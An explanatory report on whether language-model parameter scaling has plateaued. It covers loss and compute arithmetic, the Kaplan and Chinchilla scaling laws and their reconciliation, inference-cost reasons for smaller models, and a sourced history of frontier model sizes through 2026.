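# Whether parameter scaling has plateaued, and whether longer context or new architectures could replace it

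## What parameters, scaling laws and context windows are

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text and writes by choosing one piece after another. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers set during training. Between 2018 and 2023, the leading models improved as they grew much larger. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, puts OpenAI's GPT-1 at 117 million parameters, GPT-3 at 175 billion and GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion. He also estimates that the best models of late 2024 were about a tenth the size of GPT-4, although they performed better. Models can therefore improve without getting bigger. Developers can instead use computation for more training data, longer inputs or different designs, or let a finished model work longer on each answer.

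### Parameters, tokens and loss

Most current language models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Most parameters are the strengths of those connections, and a model's "size" usually means how many parameters it has.

Before a model processes a text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Each token comes from a fixed list and is often a word or part of one. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the technical description of a family of models that anyone can download, describes a list with 201,088 entries.

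Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the process. Developers start with random parameters and feed the model a sequence of tokens from a very large corpus. At each position, the model uses only the tokens up to that point to compute a probability for every possible next token. A formula scores how much probability the model gave to the actual next token. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how to adjust each parameter to make the true sequence more probable, and the process repeats with new text.

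The score is the loss, also called cross-entropy: the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Lower is better. For T predicted tokens whose correct continuations receive probabilities p₁ to p_T,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the method with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model produces these (invented) probabilities:

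| Text so far | Correct next token | Probability | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| I really | like | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.912 |

The last column adds up to 7.824, and dividing by three gives a loss of 2.608. If more training raised the probability of "chocolate" to 0.04, the loss would fall to 2.377. A loss of zero would require giving every correct token a probability of 1, which no model can do on ordinary text because people do not write predictably enough.

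Papers also report loss as perplexity or in bits. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 13.6, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13.6 equally likely tokens at each step. Log-perplexity is therefore the same as the loss, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two measures as equivalent. With base-2 logarithms, the sum for the three tokens above is about 11.3 bits, which Greene identifies as the theoretical minimum for storing them without error using that model's predictions. This is why Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a compressor.

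Losses are comparable only on the same text and with the same tokenizer. Suppose a different tokenizer splits "chocolate" into two tokens, with probabilities of 0.025 and 0.8. Their product is still 0.02, so the whole sentence is as predictable as before, but the sum of the negative log probabilities is now divided by four tokens instead of three, and the loss drops to 1.956. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, counts this among the obvious problems with comparing laboratories by their losses.

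His other objection is that loss covers only pretraining. Developers then refine the model, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Many models also learn to write out intermediate steps before answering, which uses more inference compute, the computation spent when a trained model is used. These later changes can have a large effect on capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Researchers can still use loss to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

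Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the index to IQ because modelling assumptions determine the spacing of both scales. A ten-point gain may therefore not mean the same thing at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

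### Total and active parameters, and training compute

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model stores many alternative blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from How To Scale Your Model, describes a textbook case in which the router typically picks two. A model's total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for a given token. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, lists the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active, or about 3 percent. For Mixtral 8x22B, a standard open model of 2024, the active share was 28 percent.

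Active parameters largely determine how much computation training takes. The usual rule is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

with compute measured in floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. The six comes from counting. Running a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Backpropagation takes about four more: two to find how the loss depends on the parameters, and two to pass the calculation back to the preceding layer. Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies the same rule in a database of notable models, multiplying again by the number of passes if developers train on the same data more than once.

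PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* includes a European Commission example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Six times the parameter count times the token count is about 7.5 × 10²² operations, which matches the figure in the Commission's guidance. The rule ignores the work of comparing tokens with one another, which matters little when training texts are short.

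Training compute can grow without an increase in parameters. Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B have the same number of parameters, but Meta trained Llama 3 on far more tokens. Erdil argues that developers make choices like this because smaller models cost less to run, so a developer with many users will accept a less efficient training run to get one.

With compute fixed, the rule also means that doubling the parameters halves the number of tokens. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss for that amount of compute. The best-known estimates of this split, the Kaplan law of 2020 and the Chinchilla law of 2022, differ, with Kaplan's prescribing larger models and less data. Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given result. If a new technique takes 10²⁴ operations to reach a result that used to take 3 × 10²⁴, its compute efficiency gain is 3.

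### Attention and the context window

Attention is the operation a model uses to relate each token to earlier ones. In "Maria dropped the glass and it", a good guess at the next word depends heavily on "glass". For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens and converts the matches into weights that add up to one, with closer matches getting larger weights. It then averages the earlier tokens' values using those weights. Attention runs many times, in successive layers and in parallel within each layer.

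The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same while a model is writing, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with every token the model reads or writes and takes up memory on the chips, which is one reason long inputs are expensive.

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens its developer says it can accept at once. The user's instructions, attached documents and earlier conversation must all fit within it. OpenAI lists a context window of 131,072 tokens for its gpt-oss models. It reached that length with YaRN, a technique for extending the range of positions a model can handle.

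A model's context window limits how much text it accepts, but only testing can show how well it uses a text of that length. Effective context length is the longest input at which a model still reaches a stated score on a stated task, so the number means little without both. Suppose a model accepts a million tokens, and testers ask it to combine two facts from different parts of a long document. It answers correctly 95 percent of the time at 32,000 tokens, 88 percent at 128,000 and 70 percent at 256,000. Among the lengths tested, its effective context length is 128,000 tokens if the pass mark is 85 percent, but 32,000 if the pass mark is 90 percent. An easier task, such as finding one distinctive sentence, might give a much higher number for the same model.

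### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts loss or another score from model size, data, compute or context length. A simple version for size is

L(N) = E + A / N^α

where L is the loss and N the number of parameters. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and A is a constant fitted to the data. The exponent α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. If α is 0.3, ten times the parameters cuts the part above E in half. If α is 0.1, the same tenfold increase removes only about a fifth of it.

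In an invented case, α is 0.3, E is 1.5 and the starting loss is 2.50. Three successive tenfold increases in size bring the loss to 2.00, then 1.75, then 1.63. Each step takes far more compute than the last and lowers the loss by about half as much, even though the law holds exactly. This flattening is easy to mistake for a breakdown of the law, but a breakdown would show up as losses clearly above the ones it predicts.

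Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, write that the relationship between scale and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but they stress that scaling laws are empirical regularities with no mathematical guarantee. Extrapolation is a particular worry when researchers fit a law to small models. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), which covers dense and mixture-of-experts models together, draws on more than 280 experiments on models with at most 5 billion total parameters, while DeepSeek V4-Pro has over 300 times as many.

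### Three senses of "plateau"

People who say that scaling has plateaued may mean that models have stopped getting larger, that making them larger no longer lowers loss, or that loss is still falling but the gain is no longer worth the cost. These claims need different evidence, so an argument that switches between them is suspect.

A hypothetical laboratory releases dense models of 100 billion, 300 billion and 1 trillion parameters, with losses of 2.00, 1.95 and 1.90. A million tokens cost it $1, $3 and $10 to produce, and customers will pay $2, $4 and $5. Loss has fallen with each increase in size, but the laboratory loses money on the largest model, so only value has plateaued. A competitor stays at 300 billion parameters for three generations because nothing larger fits on its machines. Its experiments show that a larger model would have a lower loss, and its customers would pay enough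 to cover the cost, so only model size has plateaued.

A plateau in loss is harder to isolate, because if extra parameters stopped lowering loss, they would normally also stop being worth paying for. The exception would be a larger model that was better at something loss does not measure.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though, as Bengio and colleagues note, its technical improvement was in line with scaling laws. The withdrawal is evidence about the model's value, not evidence against the laws. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models and found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Pretraining at OpenAI has therefore not stalled. But the trend is measured over time, so it combines the effects of larger models, more data and better methods, and it cannot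 alone show how much size contributed. Raschka takes the same data as proof that pretraining is not plateauing, but would still like to see them plotted against training compute.

This matters to forecasters because projections of AI progress often assume that added size or compute will keep improving models. Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts that the compute used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but they also list diminishing returns from larger training runs among the ways progress could stall.

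## What the fitted scaling laws predict for larger models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Their law is named after Chinchilla, the DeepMind model they trained to test it. Both groups found in their experiments that loss falls smoothly as models grow, but the Chinchilla law predicts much smaller gains from size alone than the Kaplan law does.

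### How the two groups ran their experiments

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When neither data nor training time limited a model, loss followed a power law in size with an exponent of 0.076, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent. The exponent was 0.095 for data and 0.050 for optimally allocated compute. The model size that gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute grew as compute to the power 0.73. With ten times the compute, the best model was therefore about 5.4 times as large but trained on only 1.9 times as many tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Developers trained most of the large models that followed on roughly 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

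Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. A model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large sees too few tokens, so the losses form a valley with the best size at the bottom.
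- They fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs.

In the three estimates, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With an exponent of 0.50, a model trained with ten times the compute should have about 3.2 times the parameters and train on about 3.2 times the tokens.

To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every benchmark. The result is strong, but it comes from only two large training runs.

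### Why they disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models. Shorter runs ended while the rate was still high, so their loss was higher than it would have been with a schedule that matched their length.

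Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause, which is that Kaplan and colleagues had left embedding parameters out of their counts. These parameters mostly form a table that turns each vocabulary entry into a list of numbers, and they make up a large share of a small model but a negligible share of a large one. Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla law, restricted them to the model sizes Kaplan's group had used, and removed the embeddings from the count. The resulting exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73, even though the law that produced the data had an exponent near 0.5.

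Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reran the experiments with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced a Kaplan-like result and then changed the method step by step. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for the best model size moved as follows:

| Method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's original set-up | 0.835 |
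| Also count the compute of the model's last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup, when the learning rate rises at the start | 0.602 |
| Also lower the learning rate to suit the length of each run | 0.571 |
| Tune batch size and other settings for each model size, with no lowering of the rate | 0.497 |

The learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann suspected was the cause, accounts for only a small part of the gap. The last row matches the Chinchilla result with no correction for the schedule. Most of the disagreement came from small models that Kaplan's group had miscounted or trained with unsuitable settings, which made model size look more valuable than it was.

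### The Chinchilla formula and its refit

Hoffmann's third method used this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

This equation adds a term for D, the number of training tokens, to the simple law for size. E is now the loss of an ideal predictor. A / N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and B / D^β is the penalty for training on a limited number of tokens. Because the penalties are separate terms in a sum, adding parameters does not reduce the data penalty.

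The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed that these were inconsistent with the rest of the original paper. The constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but the paper's other two methods gave about 20, and Chinchilla itself was trained with about 20. The original paper also gave the range for one exponent as 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

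Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the position and color of the dots in one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again. They got

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

which implies about 20 tokens per parameter. One cause of the original error was rounding. The unrounded β was 0.2849, and cutting it to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The other was that the fitting program had stopped before it found the best constants, which Hoffmann's group confirmed.

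### What ten times the parameters would buy

With the original constants, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, for Chinchilla's model size and data. The table applies both versions of the formula to larger runs, scaled up from Chinchilla's.

| Change from 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Compute | Fall in loss, original constants | Fall in loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
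| 10 times the parameters | 10× | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Unlimited parameters | unlimited | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| 10 times the tokens | 10× | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| 3.2 times the parameters and the tokens | 10× | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| 10 times the parameters and the tokens | 100× | 0.123 | 0.088 |

Both versions predict that making the model ten times larger while training on the same tokens would lower the loss by 0.045, and that no increase in size could lower it by much more than 0.08. The first tenfold increase therefore provides more than half of the improvement possible from size alone at this amount of data.

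The original constants and the refit disagree about data. With ten times the compute, the original constants predict a lower loss from using ten times the tokens than from increasing parameters and tokens together, which is the same error that produced the ratio of 70 tokens per parameter. In the refit, the balanced increase is best, but it lowers the loss by only 0.008 more than increasing parameters alone. The gap widens with a hundred times the compute, where increasing only parameters would lower the loss by about 0.065, compared with 0.088 for increasing both tenfold.

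If models grew while their training data stayed the same, a chart of their performance would therefore flatten quickly. The cause would be the lack of additional data, even though the curve would look like a plateau in the value of scale.

### When data run out

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters needs 21.2 trillion training tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters needs 216.2 trillion. If a developer can find only 21.2 trillion suitable tokens, 1 trillion parameters is about the largest compute-optimal size. According to the refit, increasing the model to 10 trillion parameters on the same tokens would lower the loss by only 0.018, compared with 0.034 if the tokens also increased tenfold.

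A developer could also train on the same text several times. The Chinchilla law offers little guidance here because the runs behind it made less than one full pass through their data. Kaplan and colleagues trained on small fixed datasets, stopping each run when the loss on unseen text no longer fell. As models grew, the loss stopped improving and the models began to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training text that did not carry over to new text. They estimated that a model eight times as large needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty from overfitting. They had not tuned the techniques that reduce overfitting, so this estimate may overstate how much fresh data a larger model needs.

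Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau before 2030 because of limits on data or energy. Even if the scaling law held exactly, a shortage of data would reduce the model size best suited to the available fresh text.

### Why heavy use favors smaller models

Compute-optimal training does not account for the cost of running the finished model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) adds that cost to the formula and finds that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models on more tokens than the Chinchilla law prescribes.

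If users will send and receive T tokens over the model's lifetime, at about 2 operations per parameter for each, then

total compute ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

The refit predicts that a 50-billion-parameter model can match the loss of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla if it trains on about 2.1 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training takes 6 percent more compute, but each token of use takes 29 percent less. The savings offset the extra training compute after about 0.9 trillion tokens of use, or a billion requests of 900 tokens each. A 35-billion-parameter model would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens and 30 percent more training compute than Chinchilla, and would break even after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. Below about 11 billion parameters, the size penalty alone exceeds Chinchilla's size and data penalties combined, so no amount of training data would let the model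 match Chinchilla's loss.

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to test how far the approach goes, and quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. They also found that scaling laws fitted only to ordinary ratios overestimate the benefit of extra tokens at such extremes, so a very small model probably saves less than this arithmetic suggests. The same incentive may help explain why leading models shrank in 2023 and 2024.

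### Do small exponents make scaling unsustainable?

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, argue that scaling is already a losing strategy. They put the scaling exponents of language models at roughly 0.05 to 0.10. At an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as much of the resource being scaled, and at 0.05 it takes about a million times as much. Many numerical methods in physics, they note, have an exponent of 2, so halving the error takes only 1.4 times the resources. They accept that loss keeps falling with scale but consider the energy use unsustainable, which in this report's terms is a claim that value has plateaued.

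One reply is that loss has a floor, E. Half of 1.94 is 0.97, far below either estimate of E, so under the Chinchilla law even infinite resources could not halve Chinchilla's loss. Developers can reduce only the part above the floor, which shrinks much faster in percentage terms than total loss does. Pearce and Song give exponents of 0.155 to 0.178 for that part as compute grows, so halving it takes roughly 50 to 90 times the compute.

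They also explain the small exponents. When they fitted a scaling law with no minimum loss to synthetic data from the Chinchilla law, again using small models and leaving out embeddings, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069. Kaplan's comparable figure was 0.057. Much of the apparent slowness therefore comes from fitting a curve that approaches zero to a loss that levels off above zero.

Succi and colleagues answer that the floor makes matters worse. As a model grows, the floor becomes a larger share of its total loss, so a given increase in resources removes a smaller percentage of the total. They are right about the percentage, but that does not justify measuring progress by total loss. A thought experiment suggested by Kaplan and colleagues shows why. If random tokens were added to every text, no model could predict them, so the average loss would rise by a constant and its percentage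 improvement would shrink, although the models would be just as good at predicting the real text.

Succi and colleagues also cite a theory in which the exponent is about 4 divided by the number of independent dimensions in the data. They conclude that with more than 40 dimensions, the exponent must be below 0.1. But they describe the relation as a lower bound on the exponent, which cannot show that the exponent is small.

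Their concern about cost still applies after accounting for the floor. If methods stayed the same, halving the reducible loss three times would take more than 100,000 times the compute. The 125-fold increase in compute by 2030 that Bengio and colleagues cite would be enough for only a little more than one halving. Better methods can reduce the compute needed, but scaling laws hold methods fixed and so cannot predict those improvements.

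The other reply is that a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability. Kaplan and colleagues themselves warned that smooth improvements in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in capability. Comparing Gopher with Chinchilla provides some evidence for this. The formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 0.06 below Gopher's with the original constants, and 0.03 below with the refitted ones. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 percent. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4 percent.

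By that comparison, the 0.045 reduction in loss from a tenfold larger model could be worth having. But one pair of models cannot establish how much ability improves for a given fall in loss. Chinchilla also had a different optimizer and a slightly different tokenizer, and its gains were uneven. The two models tied on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, and Chinchilla did worse in four of the MMLU subjects. The comparison shows that a small fall in loss can be useful, but not that the next one will be worth the compute.

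### What the curve cannot settle

A power law of this kind cannot produce a plateau in loss, because it assumes that every tenfold increase in parameters removes the same fraction of the loss caused by limited model size. A good fit is therefore much stronger evidence that the curve holds for the models in the experiment than for models a hundred times larger.

Kaplan's scaling laws contradict each other at around 1 trillion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. Training data grows so slowly under these laws that the loss predicted from compute falls below what that much data should allow. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the crossing point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and that their laws must fail at or before it. The Chinchilla formula avoids this contradiction because its loss can never fall below the floor plus the data penalty. But Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight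 bend in their results that a pure power law does not capture, and thought it might mean they were still overestimating the best model size for large compute budgets.

Tests on other training runs confirm that extrapolation is risky. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer one. On one large set of runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as high far outside the fitted range as inside it. The newer formula had roughly half Chinchilla's error inside the range but was hardly better far outside it. When the researchers instead fitted both formulas to an L-shaped selection of runs, the newer formula's error far outside the range was about a sixth of Chinchilla's. So a close fit to known models is a poor guide to which formula will predict much larger ones.

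Predictions also depend on which training runs the law was fitted to. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines laws fitted to models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters. At other ratios, the Chinchilla formula explained 78 percent of the variation in loss on average, and the Kaplan formula 50 percent. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) reports prediction errors of 11.8 to 13.4 percent for a Chinchilla law, compared with less than 0.72 percent for a law designed with inference efficiency in mind. Even a 3 percent error on a loss of 1.94 is about 0.06, more than the predicted reduction in loss from ten times the parameters.

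The best model size is just as uncertain. For training runs of 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues' refit is consistent with an optimal ratio of anywhere from 4 to 40 training tokens per parameter. At 10^26 operations, the best dense model could therefore have anywhere from about 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

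## How large frontier models have been since 2018

OpenAI published the sizes of GPT-1 and GPT-3 but not the size of GPT-4. The leading laboratories have generally kept such details secret since about 2023, according to Thompson (2026), an analyst who keeps a table of more than 800 models. Any history of frontier models (the most capable of their time) therefore mixes reliable numbers with guesses. In the table below, "disclosed" means that the developer or its head gave the number, "rival's claim" means that a competitor did, and "estimated" means that outsiders worked it out.

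| Date | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 | 117 million | all | disclosed |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | all | disclosed |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | all | disclosed |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | about 1.8 trillion | about 280 billion | estimated, from a leak |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | about 200 billion | not known | estimated |
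| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 400 billion | not known | estimated |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | 3 trillion | not known | disclosed |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 3 trillion | not known | disclosed |
| by April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 0.5 trillion | not known | disclosed |
| by April 2026 | Claude Opus | about 5 trillion | not known | rival's claim |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | disclosed |
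| June 2026 | Grok 4.5 (private test) | 1.5 trillion | not known | disclosed |
| July 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max (preview) | 2.4 trillion | not known | disclosed |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | disclosed |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | disclosed |
| unreleased | Grok 5 | 6 or 10 trillion | not known | announced |

### The rise to GPT-4

Growth in model size slowed well before it reversed. Models' parameter counts grew about 1,500-fold in the two years from GPT-1 to GPT-3, or roughly 39-fold a year. They then grew about tenfold in the two years and nine months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or roughly 2.3-fold a year.

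The figure for GPT-4 comes from a leak. *The LLM Parameter Lie* (2026) traces it to the research firm SemiAnalysis and gives 1.76 trillion total parameters, of which about 280 billion are active for each token. OpenAI has not confirmed either number. If they are right, GPT-4 stored ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used only 1.6 times as many for each token. It would also have used about half as many per token as Megatron-Turing NLG, a dense model from Microsoft and Nvidia that Wikipedia's *List of large language models* puts at 530 billion.

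### Inferring size from price and speed

The evidence that models then shrank is indirect. Erdil began with open models, whose sizes anyone can check. In December 2024 the best of them were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both beat the original GPT-4 on a combined benchmark score.

For closed models he used what customers could see:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second for each user |
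|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | not given |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | at most about 55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | $10 | 100 to 150 |

A model's price and speed give clues to its size because a chip has to read parameters from memory each time it generates a token. One read can serve many users, which lowers the cost per token but makes each user wait longer. Providers can therefore trade speed against cost for any model, but a smaller model can be both faster and cheaper.

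Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o took four steps:

1. He assumed that an hour on an H200, a leading Nvidia chip of the time, costs $3.
2. He used an Epoch AI model of serving costs to plot the possible speeds and costs for GPT-4 and for scaled-down versions of it.
3. He looked for the size at which OpenAI could comfortably deliver more than 100 tokens a second and still make a profit at $10 per million. The answer was about an eighth of GPT-4.
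4. An eighth of 1.8 trillion is 225 billion, which he rounded to 200 billion.

He warned that the result could easily be off by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 billion to 400 billion parameters. Much of the uncertainty came from OpenAI's profit margin, which outsiders did not know. If OpenAI made no profit, a chip costing $3 an hour would have to produce 300,000 tokens in that hour, or 83 a second across all its users. If half the price were profit, the chip would have to produce 167 a second, and if four-fifths were profit, 417. A higher margin therefore implies a smaller model.

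The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is rougher. Erdil thought that a very well-optimized system might barely break even serving the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's price and speed. Anthropic probably charged well above cost, so Sonnet was probably considerably smaller. It also slowed down only slightly on inputs of 100,000 tokens. From this, he guessed that Sonnet had 400 billion parameters.

Erdil's scaled-down models keep GPT-4's proportion of active parameters, which is another source of error that the factor of two may not cover. The version an eighth the size would have about 35 billion active parameters. Thompson lists Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model of April 2026, at 32 billion active parameters and 1 trillion in total. Kimi K2.6 therefore needs slightly less arithmetic per token than the scaled-down GPT-4 but stores more than four times as many parameters. Price is better evidence of active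 parameters than of total ones, and Thompson treats it as only one clue among several because profit margins vary so much.

Outside estimates are sometimes right. Thompson had estimated that Grok 3 and Grok 4 had about 3 trillion parameters each before Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes them, gave that figure in November 2025. This counts as one success, because Thompson's estimate for Grok 4 assumed that xAI had built it on Grok 3. He also relied on xAI's statements about its computing power, which most laboratories do not provide, and few of his other estimates for closed models can be checked against disclosed figures. Estimates based on how many facts a model can recall have even wider ranges, such as 3.2 trillion to 28.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

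### Why models shrank

Erdil dates the reversal to 2023 and attributes it mainly to the cost of serving users. ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought far more demand than developers had expected, which made it worth training smaller models for longer. Developers also used distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger one. In the simplest form, the large model writes high-quality text and the small one trains on it. Erdil thought both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably learned from larger models this way.

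The change from the Kaplan law to the Chinchilla law also favored smaller models, and so did reasoning. A chatbot that writes at human reading speed is fast enough if the user sees every token, but too slow if it writes ten hidden tokens for each visible one. Finally, developers had started to spend compute on generating training data. A laboratory can spend a lot of compute on producing each training token, and so raise its total training compute without making the model larger.

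Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, because developers could adopt the Chinchilla law only once, demand was unlikely to jump so sharply again, and better chips would make larger models affordable. He also expected larger models to gain more from a large inference budget, because a small model may fail to follow a long argument or miss complex patterns no matter how many tokens it generates.

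### The return to growth

The growth of open models since then is well documented. In July 2026 Constantin (2026), in *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it*, relayed a report that the Chinese company MiniMax was building a 2.7-trillion-parameter model. Eight days later another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced a larger one, Kimi K3. According to Moonshot's Kimi website, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months. Alibaba previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max soon afterwards, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

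Kimi K3 is larger than its predecessors in both total and active parameters, with 2.8 times as many total parameters as Kimi K2.6 and more than three times as many active ones. Moonshot says that K3 trails the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, so its size shows what an open developer can build but is little evidence of how large frontier models are.

Open models have not kept growing since July either. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, still has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active, according to Hermes (2026), in *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label*, a blog post written by an AI system. The new flagship from the French company Mistral is smaller. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that it has 1 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained for about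 two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips.

Musk is the main source of figures for closed models. In November 2025 he said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters. In April 2026 he said that xAI was training seven models, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but did not say which would become Grok 5. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December, although xAI had planned it for the first quarter of the year. The 10-trillion-parameter model is therefore evidence of what xAI has tried to train, but not yet evidence that a model of that size is good enough or cheap enough to sell.

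The Grok models that xAI deployed shrank before they grew again. Also in April, Musk said that Grok 4.20 had 0.5 trillion parameters, a sixth as many as Grok 4. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reports that the next base model, V9-Medium, finished training at 1.5 trillion parameters. xAI built Grok 4.5 on that model, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. Grok 4.5 is thus three times as large as Grok 4.20 but half as large as Grok 3.

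Musk also put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet at about 1 trillion parameters and Claude Opus at about 5 trillion. These are a competitor's claims, and Anthropic has not confirmed them. Thompson's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is also about 5 trillion, but he takes executives' public comments into account, so his estimate may not be independent of Musk's. Vladimir Nesov, who forecasts AI hardware, guesses 3 trillion from the chips Anthropic probably uses. Anthropic has also not confirmed reports that Claude Mythos has 10 trillion parameters.

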